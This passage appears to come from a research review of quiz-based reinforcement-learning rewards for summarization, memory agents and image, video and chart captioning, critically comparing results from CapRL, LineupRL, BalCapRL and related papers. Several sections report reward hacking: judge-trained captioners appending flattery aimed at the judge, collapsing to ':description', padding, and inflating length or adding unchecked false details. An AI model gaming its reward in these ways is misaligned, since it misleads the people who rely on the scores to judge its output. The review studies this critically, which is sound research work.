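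The best version reached a ROUGE-2 score of 11.6 on CNN articles, compared with 10.9 for the best earlier system listed in the paper. But the bonus rewarded exactly what ROUGE-2 counts, so the higher score isn't evidence that the questions helped. The reader was also weak. When each article had one question, about a name, it answered 46 percent correctly in training and 13 percent on new articles. There were no human ratings.

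In their 2019 run, Arumae and Liu compared a version trained with questions about names to one trained without questions. On CNN articles, the version with questions scored 9.4 on ROUGE-2 and the one without scored 7.3. Taking an article's first three sentences scored 11.5. The questions may not explain the whole gain, because the version without them learned only by imitation, while the other also used reinforcement learning and all the other reward terms.

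Another of their results makes it doubtful that the questions were the main reason for the summarizer's performance. The reader could fill in 35 percent of the blanked-out root words without any text, and only 36 percent with summaries from the version without questions. For names, it could fill in 16 percent without text and 33 percent with those summaries. Questions about names therefore depended much more on the summary, yet on Daily Mail articles, training with either kind of question produced about equally good summarizers, with ROUGE-2 scores of 12.0 for root words and 11.9 for names.

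Crowd workers also took a fill-in-the-blank quiz using the summaries. They filled in 62 percent of the blanks correctly with the question-trained summaries, 54 percent with summaries from the version trained without questions, and 52 percent with summaries from a standard system that wrote its own sentences. But they rated the standard system's summaries and the question-trained ones equally informative, at 2.14 out of 5. The extracted summaries appeared as bold text inside the full article, so workers could also look for answers in the rest of the article. Each system also had its own 20 articles, some of which may have been easier.

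Scialom and colleagues combined ROUGE-L with their two quiz scores (reader confidence and answer overlap). One run weighted the three equally, while another took the weights from a regression on human ratings, which gave confidence the most weight. In both runs, half of the training objective was imitation of human summaries. Three people then rated summaries of 50 articles.

| Training | Readability | Relevance |
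|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Combined reward, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Combined reward, fitted weights | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, plus quiz-only training on social media posts | 6.60 | 6.26 |
| Fitted weights, plus quiz-only training on other news articles | 6.40 | 6.75 |
| Fitted weights, plus quiz-only training on the test articles | 6.89 | 6.80 |

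The two combined rewards produced summaries with nearly the same total under the fitted weights, 136.43 and 136.40, but the summaries differed by a full point in readability. People noticed this difference easily, yet the total did not reflect it, even though its weights were fitted to human ratings.

The last three rows come closest to isolating the effect of the quiz reward. In those runs, half of the training texts had no human summary, so the policy learned from them through quiz scores alone. Adding news articles without summaries raised relevance by more than half a point, while readability fell clearly in one run and hardly at all in the other. Adding social media posts made little difference to relevance. But the policy still learned from ROUGE-L and imitation on the other half of its data, and in the last row it had also trained on the articles used for the ratings.

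Scialom and colleagues gave imitation a weight of 0.5 in their training, so their claim that imitation isn't needed to keep summaries readable doesn't follow from their results. The weight was 0.0016 in the mixed run by Paulus and colleagues that they were improving on.

Gunasekara and colleagues wrote questions from the human summary and checked the answers in the policy's summary to measure recall, then did the reverse to measure precision. The reward was the average similarity of the answers, based on the number of character changes needed to turn one answer into the other. It included no ROUGE or fluency term.

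Character similarity is a poor measure of whether an answer is right. In the paper's example, the two participants in a conversation are labeled "person_0" and "person_1". The human summary says both are visiting a grandmother, but the policy's summary mentions only person_1. That incomplete answer scores 0.381. By the same formula, naming the wrong person would score 0.875, because the labels differ in only one of eight characters. The reward therefore barely penalized confusing the speakers, which is a serious error in a conversation summary.

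The summaries improved anyway. For BART, one of the three models trained, ROUGE-2 on conversations rose from 32.1 to 33.9, although the reward didn't include ROUGE-2. Specialists in language processing compared summaries of 60 texts from before and after the quiz training. They judged BART's later summary more factually consistent in 31 cases and the earlier one in 7, and preferred the later one for overall quality in 34 cases and the earlier one in 10. A second model, PEGASUS, also improved on both.

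This is the best early evidence for a quiz reward because the quiz was the only measure of quality used. But the policy had already learned to summarize by imitation, and a penalty kept it close to that starting point. No control run used the same amount of extra training with another reward based on the human summaries. Together, the four runs support using a quiz to improve a summarizer that already writes well. They don't show what would happen if a policy were trained to maximize the quiz score without that starting point and penalty.

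### Notes for a known question

More recent work applies the same idea to memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so for a long document or months of conversation, a memory agent reads one piece at a time and keeps notes. A model later answers questions from the notes, and training rewards the agent when the answers are correct. An important difference between these systems is whether the agent has access to the question while it writes the notes.

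In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the model the question before it reads the text. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and rewrites a 1,024-token memory after each chunk. It then answers using only the question and the memory, and the reward for a correct answer applies to every step.

The main test used questions built the same way as those in the first stage of training. The larger MemAgent model, with 14 billion parameters, answered 80 percent of the questions correctly on texts of 7,000 tokens and 71 percent on texts of 3.5 million. On five other question sets, it averaged 51.0, compared with 42.0 for the original model reading the text directly. On two summarization tasks, its average ROUGE recall was 2 to 3 points higher than the original model's.

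Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent learned general memory skills "rather than abilities specific to the QA task". The summarization results support this only weakly, because a longer summary can raise recall without being better. MemAgent also read the text piece by piece, unlike the original model, so training wasn't the only difference between them.

MemAgent's notes are much less useful when it doesn't see the question while reading. In *Learning to Remember*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026) later ran it once with the question available during reading and once with the question withheld until the end. Withholding the question lowered its average score from 59.9 to 17.7 on seven sets of questions about facts in documents and conversations, and from 55.4 to 7.6 on LongMemEval, which tests memory of past conversations.

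In six other tasks, the agent received labeled examples and then had to classify a new item. Withholding the question raised the average on these tasks from 34.7 to 43.4, perhaps because the agent threw away useful examples when it knew which item it would have to classify. The comparison puts MemAgent at a disadvantage because its training always included the question, but it still shows that MemAgent's notes can support good answers without being a general record of the text.

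Some rewards encourage narrow notes more directly. *Look Back to Reason Forward* (2025) adds a bonus at each step for any increase in the number of the correct answer's words that the memory contains. A memory consisting of just the answer would earn the full bonus, and probably the reward for answering correctly too. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) also gives the policy the question, but a separate, frozen model writes the answer. It adds rewards for intermediate steps.

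### Notes for unknown questions

*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) hides the questions from the model until its notes are finished, as CapRL does with captions. It trains Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to maintain a short summary, a list of facts and a list of dated events. A fixed search method then retrieves relevant notes, and a frozen 32-billion-parameter model answers the questions from them.

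Average performance on data like the training data rose from 0.389 to 0.642, but the notes became much longer. The lengths below are in thousands of tokens.

| Dataset | Source length | Notes before training | Notes after training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 10.6 | 3.3 | 10.1 | 0.338 | 0.786 |
| HotpotQA | 9.7 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 0.637 | 0.832 |
| NLU | 6.1 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 0.381 | 0.658 |
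| BookSum | 15.4 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.130 | 0.187 |

On SQuAD, the trained policy's notes were almost as long as the documents. Storing the documents unedited and retrieving the two best-matching pieces scored 0.762, nearly as much as the trained policy, so most of the improvement could come from learning to discard less text. On NLU, a classification task, unedited storage scored only 0.508, so the policy seems to have learned something useful about organizing the examples.

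The reward explains the length of the notes, because its brevity bonus is only 0.05 times the share of the source's length that the policy saves. Halving notes that are as long as the source adds 0.025, which increases the total reward only if it results in fewer than 2.5 lost correct answers per 100 questions.

Even here, the policy earned points for valid commands to the memory system as well as for answers, and a judge model checked whether each update suited its type of memory. Without the judge's part of the reward, the average score fell from 0.642 to 0.543. Wang, Takanobu and colleagues call this "catastrophic performance degradation", but the untrained model scored only 0.389, so about 60 percent of the gain didn't need the judge. That result is more encouraging for the question-answering reward than their description suggests.

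They also tested the agent on MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark with much longer texts. The agent averaged 0.592, compared with 0.502 for storing the text unedited and retrieving from it. They present the benchmark's tasks as outside the training distribution, although they had adapted two of the nine tasks for training. On Banking77 and Clinic, two classification tasks that weren't in the training data, the agent scored 0.70 and 0.73. The same 32-billion-parameter reader scored 0.77 and 0.86 when it received up to 32,000 tokens of the source directly.

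*Learning to Remember* introduces a successor called UMA, which also writes its notes before it receives the questions. The policy writes 16 versions of the notes for each text, and every version is scored on the same questions, unlike the captions in CapRL. The reward for the notes is the average correctness of the answers, plus a smaller term for valid commands.

UMA's answers are weaker evidence about its notes, however, because the agent can also search the original text when it answers. Across 13 datasets it averaged 75.9, and turning off that search cut the average to 57.7. A version trained to answer by searching, without taking notes, averaged 62.6. The notes hardly mattered on ConvoMem, a set of questions about conversations, where that version scored 86.2 and the full agent scored 87.1. They mattered much more on MSC, another conversation dataset, where the scores were 27.4 and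 66.2. Without such comparisons, we couldn't tell whether a high score came from good notes or good searching.

Reinforcement learning raised UMA's scores by an average of 19 points on the six datasets used in training and 13 points on the seven others. Much of the 13-point gain comes from TREC-Fine, a more finely labeled version of a training dataset, where the score rose from 20 to 75. On the four conversation datasets that weren't used in training, the average gain was only 2.5 points.

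Some reported successes involve less transfer than that. *Memory-R1* (2025) rewards its answering model for exactly matching the correct answer. *DeltaMem* (2026) compares its results with Memory-R1's on LoCoMo, a dataset of long conversations, and points out that Memory-R1 trained directly on that dataset.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, tested how much the training data matters by keeping the method of note-taking fixed and training only the answering model. After training on 60 LongMemEval questions, the model's word overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.141 to 0.151 on other LongMemEval questions, but only from 0.119 to 0.120 on LoCoMo. They report that training on both datasets gave the best results on each, but their LoCoMo figures by question type contradict this. Averaged over all the questions, those figures come to 0.131 for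 training on LoCoMo alone and 0.120 for training on both.

He and colleagues also found that their model learned nothing from exact-match rewards when it produced only four answers per question, because all four were nearly always wrong.

### Correct answers and faithful notes

Gaps and errors in the notes lower the score only if a question covers them. HaluMem, a benchmark for memory systems, therefore separately reports whether the notes preserve the required information without adding invalid content (integrity), whether the stored notes are correct (accuracy), and what share of later questions the system answers correctly.

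Accuracy, integrity and question-answering scores can differ widely for the same system. *NLPG* (2026) reports that a system called MemoBase scored 92 percent on accuracy, 15 percent on integrity and 36 percent on later questions. Most of what it wrote down was right, but it evidently left out most of what it should have kept. NLPG's own method had the highest accuracy and the most correct answers on held-out data. Choosing a system by its answers would therefore have meant passing over ProMem, which had the highest integrity.

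Designers can also check the notes during training. DeltaMem gives 80 percent of its reward for how well the updated memory matches a target memory, and none for answering later questions. This reward covers facts that no question would have tested. But a model generates the target memories, so any omissions or mistakes in them become part of the reward.

*TRUSTMEM* (2026) checks each update to the notes for missing, distorted or invented information. On Mem-α's validation data, GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, found an important omission in 8.08 percent of the trained agent's updates, a distortion in 0.14 percent and an invention in 0.01 percent, the lowest rates among the methods compared. GPT-4o-mini is a small model and may have missed some errors, but it is plausible that omissions are the most common error, because any agent that shortens a text has to leave things out.

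Questions can test a record more thoroughly if each answer depends on many entries. Zhang, Gui and colleagues built Ledger-QA for this purpose, using invented conversations in which a user mentions purchases over many sessions. If the agent misses one relevant purchase, its answer to a question about total spending will be wrong. After reinforcement learning on other tasks, UMA gave exactly correct answers 34 percent of the time, up from 19 percent. A version trained on separate ledgers reached 49 percent.

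Even these scores depend on both the quality of the notes and the skill of the model using them. In a separate arithmetic test, the model added five random amounts correctly only about 25 percent of the time, both before and after training on ledgers, so the improvement probably didn't come from better arithmetic. But the model may have gotten some totals wrong by incorrectly adding up notes that were complete and accurate.

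## Training runs on image, video and chart captions

In the runs on images, videos and charts, the quiz usually supplied all or nearly all of the reward, so changes in the captions are easier to trace to the quiz than in the runs on summaries and memory. The results conflict. CapRL's captioner improved on nearly all the tests its developers chose, but training with a quiz modeled on CapRL's made captions of time-series charts worse on most tests other than the quiz itself.

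### Questions from blind users

In *CapWAP*, five years before CapRL, Fisch, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained an image captioner on question-answering scores. They wanted captions for particular groups of users, such as the blind people who photograph things with the VizWiz app and ask about them. An ordinary captioner might describe a green bus when the user wants to know where the bus is going. They treated a group's past questions as a record of what its members want to know, and rewarded captions that would answer such questions about new images.

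The reader was a version of BERT that either picks a phrase from the caption as its answer or abstains. The reward was the word overlap between its answer and the correct one. On VizWiz photographs, the average overlap was 12.6 percent for a captioner trained only on ordinary human captions and 28.5 percent after quiz training. Human raters compared the first captioner's output with that of a similar quiz-trained version, and found the quiz-trained caption more informative about the question in 37 percent of cases and less informative in 20 percent. They saw no difference in the other 43 percent, so the benefit to people was probably smaller than the doubled score suggests.

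Fisch and colleagues also tested each captioner on questions from the other datasets. The table shows the average word overlap in percent.

| Questions used in training | Tested on VQA | Tested on GQA | Tested on Visual7W | Tested on VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | 33.8 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| GQA | 24.8 | 20.2 | 12.6 | 13.5 |
| Visual7W | 26.0 | 11.4 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| VizWiz | 23.9 | 12.0 | 12.2 | 31.3 |
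| None (ordinary captions) | 25.5 | 11.7 | 12.8 | 14.1 |

The captioners' gains were mostly specific to the kind of question they had trained on. Training on VizWiz questions more than doubled the score on VizWiz, but it made the captions slightly less useful than ordinary ones for answering VQA and Visual7W questions. The images may explain part of this, since blind users' phone pictures look different from the photographs in the other datasets. However, the captioner trained on VQA questions did slightly better on Visual7W than the one trained on Visual7W.

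One run rewarded a caption for containing the correct answer anywhere, instead of using a reader to score it. More VizWiz captions then contained the correct answer (39.0 percent, compared with 34.3 percent under the reader's reward), but the reader gave exactly the right answer less often (13.5 percent compared with 22.0). Fisch and colleagues think many of these captions contained the answer only in irrelevant or garbled text.

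### CapRL's results

CapRL's policy and its reader both have about 3 billion parameters. After training on about 75,000 images, the policy captioned the images of 11 existing question-answering benchmarks. A text-only model then answered the questions from the captions alone. Xing and colleagues report that the average score rose from 39.9 before training to 48.3 after. Captions from a 72-billion-parameter model of the same family also scored 48.3. Captioners trained with two different judge rewards scored 42.5 and 38.4.

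About two-thirds of the gain came from the four chart and infographic benchmarks. The score on InfographicVQA rose from 40.2 to 64.8, but on MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, it rose only from 22.6 to 23.4. The captioner trained with the worse judge scored 24.5 on MathVision, higher than CapRL, so the captions probably have little influence on the answers there.

This caption-only test closely resembles the reward, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge. In both, a text-only model answers questions from the caption, and the model in the test is a fine-tuned version of the reader used in training. The questions and images were new, so the captioner had learned more than the quirks of its training questions. But if it had also learned a layout that suits this reader, that would have raised the test score too. The tie with the much larger captioner is also hard to interpret, because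 only CapRL's captioner had been trained to write for this small reader, which may fail to use everything in the larger model's captions.

*BalCapRL*, which proposes a different reward, tested the released CapRL captioner on the CaptionQA benchmark. It scored 82.6, up from 70.0 before training, while BalCapRL's own captioner of the same size scored 75.0. These results come from a rival team with no reason to flatter CapRL, so they are good evidence that quiz training helps captions answer other people's questions about images. *BalCapRL* also criticizes the length and fluency of CapRL's captions, and *CCCaption* (2026) attributes wordiness and severe hallucinations in captioning to reinforcement learning.

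The same rival evaluation tested the CapRL model on direct questions, with the image in view. The model averaged 72.3 on ten general vision benchmarks, compared with 72.6 before training. It did better on some, including MMBench, and worse on others, including DocVQA. This fits the earlier point that CapRL mostly teaches the model to write down what it can already see.

### Training other models on the captions

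A more independent way to test the captions is to train another model on them. In this test the model sees the images, and no reader has to answer questions from a caption. Xing and colleagues joined a language model to an image encoder and trained the combination on a million image–caption pairs in each run. Some runs used captions from the existing datasets ShareGPT4V and DenseFusion. They then gave the model the same instruction training in every run and tested it on 12 benchmarks.

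| Language model and image encoder | No extra captions | ShareGPT4V | DenseFusion | CapRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B with a Qwen2.5 encoder | 55.5 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a Qwen2.5 encoder | 58.7 | 59.0 | 60.2 | 62.2 |
| InternLM2.5-7B with a CLIP encoder | 55.6 | 56.4 | 57.4 | 59.6 |

CapRL's advantage over DenseFusion was 2 to 3 points in every row, including the last, where neither component came from the Qwen family. Its captions therefore also help models unrelated to its reader. Because CapRL's captions covered different images from the other two datasets, Xing and colleagues ran a second comparison in which CapRL recaptioned those datasets' images. The average rose from 56.7 to 58.7 on ShareGPT4V's images and from 57.1 to 59.9 on DenseFusion's, so the captions themselves made a difference.

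This doesn't show that quiz training caused the improvement. The comparison didn't include a run on captions the policy wrote before quiz training. The policy started as a more recent model than the ones that wrote the rival captions, so it might have written better captions even without CapRL. The datasets also had equal numbers of captions but not necessarily equal amounts of text, and longer captions would have given the new model more to learn from on each image.

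The benchmarks are also all question-answering tests, so they favor captions that focus on what people tend to ask. In the table's first row, more than half of CapRL's advantage over DenseFusion came from InfographicVQA and MM-Vet, a test of combined skills. CapRL's captions did 0.9 points worse than DenseFusion's on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations in everyday photographs.

### Videos

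For CapRL++, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B first on images and then on about 20,000 videos, mostly shorter than 30 seconds. The reward still came mainly from the quiz, with smaller terms for length and valid timestamps. On video benchmarks in a caption-only test, the average score rose from 41.2 to 47.5. The largest relative gain was on TimeLens-Bench, which tests timing, where the score rose from 10.4 to 21.4.

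The captions were also useful for training other models. Yang and colleagues compared four sets of captions for the same 178,000 videos. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9 over eight benchmarks when trained on the CapRL++ captions and 40.6 when trained on the best rival set, from a captioner called Tarsier2. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 50.2 and 45.0.

Nearly all of this advantage came from three benchmarks about locating events in time. On those three, the smaller model averaged 25.9 with the CapRL++ captions and 13.0 with Tarsier2's. On the other five, it averaged 57.9 and 57.2. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to the explicit timestamps in the CapRL++ captions. They also say that Qwen3-VL was already good at writing timestamps on request before the quiz training, and again no run used captions from the untrained model. The caption-only test did include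 the untrained model, so it gives better evidence that training improved the timing information in the captions.

Some of what the policy learned carried over between images and videos. Training on images alone raised the average on five caption-only image benchmarks from 47.4 to 49.3, and training on videos alone raised it by the same amount. The quiz may have mainly taught the policy a general habit of including more checkable details, which would transfer more easily than an ability to recognize more things in photographs. Videos would probably be a poor substitute for images in teaching that ability.

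### Three rewards on the same charts

LineupRL compared rewards under more controlled conditions. Zhang and colleagues trained three models to caption time-series charts, all starting from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as CapRL had. One received a quiz reward modeled on CapRL's, one a judge reward, and one a new reward for captions that let a model pick out the right series. All three runs used the same optimizer settings, and the same frozen 14-billion-parameter language model served as the reader, the judge, and the model that picked out the series.

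The quiz run used fewer charts (7,243 compared with 9,500) but went through them more times. For each run, Zhang and colleagues kept the version of the captioner that scored highest on that run's reward, measured on a separate set of charts.

Training with the quiz raised the reader's accuracy on charts outside the training set from 28.7 to 61.9 percent. Zhang and colleagues then gave two other language models, GLM-4-9B and Phi-4, each caption along with four similar series printed as numbers, and asked which series the caption described. Random guessing would score 0.25. They also measured entailment, the share of human or other reference captions whose content the new caption implies. BEDTime and CaTS-Bench are benchmarks that pair time series with descriptions.

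| Captioner | BEDTime: right series picked | BEDTime: references implied | CaTS-Bench: right series picked | CaTS-Bench: references implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.550 | 0.296 | 0.751 | 0.352 |
| Quiz reward | 0.448 | 0.286 | 0.599 | 0.299 |
| Judge reward | 0.544 | 0.118 | 0.694 | 0.033 |
| Identification reward | 0.709 | 0.400 | 0.886 | 0.611 |

Quiz training removed about a third of the models' advantage over chance at picking out the right series. Scoring the same captions twice changes these accuracies by only about 0.005, so scoring noise can't explain the drop. Each captioner came from a single training run, though, and a second run could have given a different result.

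Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three more models, including the 14-billion-parameter model that had read the captions during training. That model also picked the right series less often when it used captions written after quiz training. Its accuracy fell from 0.664 to 0.624 on BEDTime and from 0.873 to 0.746 on CaTS-Bench. A mismatch between readers therefore can't explain the drop either. Even with the same reader, the captions had become better for answering the quiz and worse for a different task.

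The quiz rewarded captions for giving positions and hardly ever for giving sizes. The effect is visible in captions of the example chart from the audit of the questions, in which the series falls from about 68 to about 16. The quiz-trained captioner gave 21 time positions and no values, and stated the locations of the highest and lowest points three times each, in slightly different words. The captioner trained with the identification reward described the same chart in fewer characters, with nine positions and nine values.

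Missing values don't account for the whole decline. Zhang and colleagues had rewritten the CaTS-Bench reference captions to contain no numbers, yet the model's captions implied fewer of those references after quiz training than before. Repeating the high and low points seems to have displaced other information about the shape of the curve.

In another test, a small model read only the captions and tried to reconstruct the series or forecast its next values. Quiz training made reconstructions worse for two sets of electrical transformer readings, raising the error on one from 0.063 to 0.188. But it improved reconstructions of a river's flow and of electricity demand, where the error fell from 0.435 to 0.261. This may be because levels matter more in some of these series and timing matters more in others. Repeating the last value forecasts the transformer readings fairly well and electricity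 demand badly, so leaving values out of a caption loses more for the transformer readings. For someone who needs to know when demand peaks, the quiz-trained captions may have been better.

### Picking out the right series

The identification reward uses the task from the test above, picking the described series out of four, instead of written questions. A frozen model chooses four times, with the true series in a different position each time, and the reward is proportional to the share of correct choices. Nobody has to write questions or an answer key, because the trainers know which series the policy saw.

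The three wrong candidates, called distractors, are difficult to design. Zhang and colleagues tried altering the true series by shuffling it, reversing it, or cutting and pasting pieces, but the model then picked the true series 72.5 percent of the time without any caption, presumably because the altered series looked unnatural. Even a perfect caption could then have raised accuracy by only 27.5 points, compared with 75 if the model had been guessing at random.

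They therefore chose distractors from other real series of the same length, with nearly the same average, spread, minimum and maximum as the true series, and limited how much of its sequence a distractor could share. A caption that states only the approximate level is then no longer enough to identify the true series. Without a caption, the two evaluation models picked the right series between 18 and 29 percent of the time in tests with these distractors.

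The test in which models pick the right series has the same form as this reward, so it favors the captioner trained on that reward, just as the caption-only test favors CapRL. On the other tests, which are more independent of the reward, this captioner's descriptions also implied the most reference captions and had the lowest error in all eight forecasting and reconstruction comparisons, although one was a statistical tie.

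The identification reward gives no credit for describing a feature that all four candidates share, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a caption can identify the right series while containing false statements. The reward also needs a capable model to pick the series. When that model had 7 billion parameters or fewer, the captions implied no more of the reference captions than before training. Using eight candidates instead of four raised accuracy at picking the right series on BEDTime from 0.709 to 0.790, but lowered the share of CaTS-Bench references that the captions implied from 0.611 to 0.391. The extra candidates seem to have encouraged details that tell series apart at the expense of a general description.

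### How the judge rewards failed

Every team that tried a judge reward reported problems, though the problems differed. In CapRL's experiment, the captions shrank to ":description" under a judge that had been trained on many short captions from text-to-image datasets. The 38.4 score for the captioner trained with this judge probably predates the collapse, since the captioner's published sample is a full paragraph about an opinion poll.

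The judge whose scores led to padding and self-praise was the policy model before training. The padded captions still scored 42.5 on the caption-only test, up from 39.9 before training. In the CapRL++ video experiment, a judge reward raised the average from 41.2 to 44.7, more than half the gain that the quiz reward produced. Yang and colleagues also soften the original verdict, saying only that judge rewards "can be unreliable in practice".

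Small judges and short prompts may not fully explain the failures in CapRL's experiment. Zhang and colleagues used a larger judge, gave it the true values of the series, and told it to put accuracy first and not to reward length. The policy still learned to end almost every caption by telling the judge that the caption was good. These assurances grew from 12.1 percent of the text before training to 43.8 percent after it, so the reward had amplified an existing tendency.

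Despite this, the judge-trained captions were better than the untrained model's in all eight forecasting and reconstruction comparisons. They contained useful numbers as well as the flattery. The quiz-trained captions had no flattery, and the published example had no numbers.

Other studies found that judges can reward leaving things out or adding empty phrases. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports that rewards based on one overall grade quickly reduced invented details, but partly because the captions omitted more facts. *BalCapRL* splits captions into separate statements and has a model check each one. Its full reward counts a statement only if it concerns something a person could point to in the image. A captioner trained without that rule described three stone blocks as serene, contemplative and a reminder of nature's beauty. The model scored 70.0 on CaptionQA before this training, 63.5 after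 training without the rule, and 75.0 after training with it.

CapRL's comparison between quizzes and judges was also uneven. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote the quiz questions and answers from the images in advance, while the judges had only about 3 billion parameters. The quiz-trained policy therefore benefited indirectly from a much stronger model. An equally strong judge might have worked better, or the policy might have found subtler ways to exploit it.

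### Why the quiz helped in one case and hurt in the other

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the type of source, and the high share of unusable questions in their audit supports them. Charts can still work as sources, since CapRL's largest gains were on charts and infographics. Those images usually contain titles, labels and printed figures, which give a question writer many separate facts to ask about, while the LineupRL charts had only a single curve and a few numbers along the axes.

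Wrong answer keys are probably not the main reason for the poor captions either, because Zhang and colleagues trained only on questions that had passed their check. But those questions were extremely repetitive. CapRL did well with one question per image, so having only about three per chart shouldn't have been a serious problem if the questions had varied more from chart to chart.

The repetition came partly from the ban on questions about exact values. The ban still allowed questions about approximate values, such as whether the series fell to about 15, 30, 45 or 60. The captioner trained with the identification reward learned to state approximate values from the same charts, and those values helped. The comparison therefore shows that a narrow quiz can damage captions, but it isn't a fair test of the best quiz someone could write for a time series.

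CapRL penalized the policy for drifting from its starting point, but Zhang and colleagues didn't in any of their three runs. Their captioner with the identification reward still improved, so training without the penalty isn't always harmful. A policy with a narrow reward may need the penalty more, because its reward won't fall if it loses skills that the questions don't test.

Differences between the tests explain much of the disagreement. Both policies improved at helping a reader answer questions like those in their training. CapRL's other tests also consisted of questions about images, which a model answered either from the captions or after training on them. LineupRL's other tests required something the quiz never had. If Zhang and colleagues had reported only the quiz, the gain of 33 percentage points would have made their run look like a success.

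Each team also compared its own method with alternatives it had built itself. Zhang and colleagues checked every quiz question and trained with the quiz for twice as many passes as with their own reward, but a team that favored quizzes would probably have noticed the missing values and revised the questions. Xing and colleagues had an incentive to make the quiz look good, and they chose tests on which training with a good quiz was likely to help. BalCapRL's result on CaptionQA makes it unlikely that the benefit for images came only from their choices.

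A fairer comparison would require rerunning the chart experiment with questions about approximate levels and changes, and with a penalty for drift. It would also require testing CapRL's image captions the way LineupRL's were tested, by asking a model to pick the described photograph from four similar ones.

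## Length, unasked errors and readability after training

When Yang and colleagues trained CapRL++ on videos without a length penalty, the captions kept getting longer, and more than 30 percent of them reached the maximum output length and were cut off. The quiz score did not reflect this problem, because a longer caption covers more possible answers and, as the algebra showed, words that no question tests do not lower the score.

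Yang and colleagues therefore added a length term to the reward. For a caption of $L$ tokens it is

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L \le 2048 \\ (3072 - L)/1024 & \text{if } 2048 < L \le 3072 \\ 0 & \text{if } L > 3072 \end{cases}$$

A caption of 2,560 tokens gets half the credit. With this term, caption length stabilized, and the captioner did about as well on several video benchmarks with shorter captions. Generating captions during training also became about 9 percent faster. Much of the extra text had evidently been useless even for answering questions. Without the term, training could still favor that text, because it rewarded even a slight gain over the other captions in a group and did not penalize length.

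The term stops runaway growth but doesn't make captions concise. Its threshold is roughly 1,500 English words, which is long for a clip of under 30 seconds, and a caption of 2,000 tokens earns the same credit as one of 200. The term wouldn't have shortened the original CapRL captions either, because they were far below the threshold. In the BalCapRL paper, Ye and colleagues found that the released image captioner's captions had an average length of 403, three times the average of 131 before quiz training.

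### Coverage rises faster than accuracy

Yang and colleagues also scored their image captions on HAT, a benchmark for caption quality. Coverage rose from 59.3 before training to 73.7 after it, while factuality rose only from 79.3 to 80.5. A 72-billion-parameter model of the same family scored 69.7 on coverage and 83.8 on factuality, so the small trained model's captions covered more but were less accurate.

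The earlier algebra predicts this, since coverage raises the reward directly, but a false detail lowers it only if a question asks about that detail. A policy that has learned to write down more of what it sees, without seeing any better, will probably keep making mistakes at about the same rate.

Factuality here is the share of a caption's statements that are true, so the number of errors can grow while the score stays steady. If a caption grows from 40 statements to 120, in line with the tripling that Ye and colleagues measured, the number of false statements rises from about 8 to about 23 at the HAT rates.

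Accuracy fell on videos. In the table, recall is the share of a reference description's content that the caption mentions, and precision is the share of the caption's content that a judge model accepts. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
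| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower precision partly to occasional hallucinations and partly to true details that the references leave out. The omissions can't account for all of it, because they had relaxed the scoring to accept visually plausible details missing from the references. That should have kept many true additions from being counted as errors, and it may have done the same for some invented ones.

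*CCCaption* reports that captions became markedly less correct late in training, while the quiz reward was still rising. It concludes that the policy had learned to answer the questions while adding false details that no question covered. If so, stopping earlier would have given better captions with a lower reward.

The same paper tested the released CapRL captioner on images from nine datasets by splitting each caption into separate claims and having a model check them. The average score fell from 67.8 before quiz training to 66.9 after it. *CCCaption* calls this a significant increase in hallucination, but the drop is less than a point, and HAT showed a rise of about the same size. The change also varied by type of image, with a gain of 2.1 points on charts from ChartQA and a loss of 3.2 on MME, a general perception benchmark. On images, quiz training seems to leave accuracy per statement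 roughly unchanged, and the captions contain more errors mainly because they contain more statements.

### Whether the captions read worse

Ye and colleagues argue that quiz training also harms fluency. Their main evidence comes from CapArena, in which a model picks the better of two descriptions, one from the captioner being tested and one from another captioner. Scores run from −100, for losing every comparison, to 100. CapRL's captioner scored −34.0 before quiz training and −50.6 after it.

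But *CCCaption* ran CapArena on the same captioner, with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, and the score rose instead, from −6.9 to 17.6. The judge or some other detail of the scoring must have caused the difference, and neither team had people rate these captions. CapArena also measures overall preference, so a low score could reflect length, errors or clumsy writing. On Ye and colleagues' own combined measure of accuracy, coverage and language, CapRL's captions improved slightly, from 46.2 to 47.4.

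BalCapRL's own training runs give better evidence about length because the researchers could vary one thing at a time. The reward has three parts: the share of the caption's statements that are true and concern something visible, the share of a reference caption's content that it covers, and a model's rating of its clarity, fluency and coherence. The policy gets the reward from the rating only if the caption's length is between a lower and an upper multiple of the reference's length.

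Removing the language part of the reward raised average length from 203 to 375 and lowered the CapArena score from −12.0 to −51.0, close to CapRL's result. No quiz was involved, so the increase in length is not limited to quiz rewards. It can happen whenever a reward measures content but not readability.

They also varied the length limits and tested the captions on both CapArena and the CaptionQA quiz.

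| Limits, as multiples of the reference's length | Average length | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 131 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| 0 to 3 | 80 | 71.4 | −31.0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 121 | 74.0 | −17.7 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 203 | 75.3 | −19.0 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 313 | 75.9 | −62.7 |
| 0.5 to 5 | 355 | 75.5 | −72.0 |
| 0.5 to 6 | 280 | 75.8 | −36.7 |

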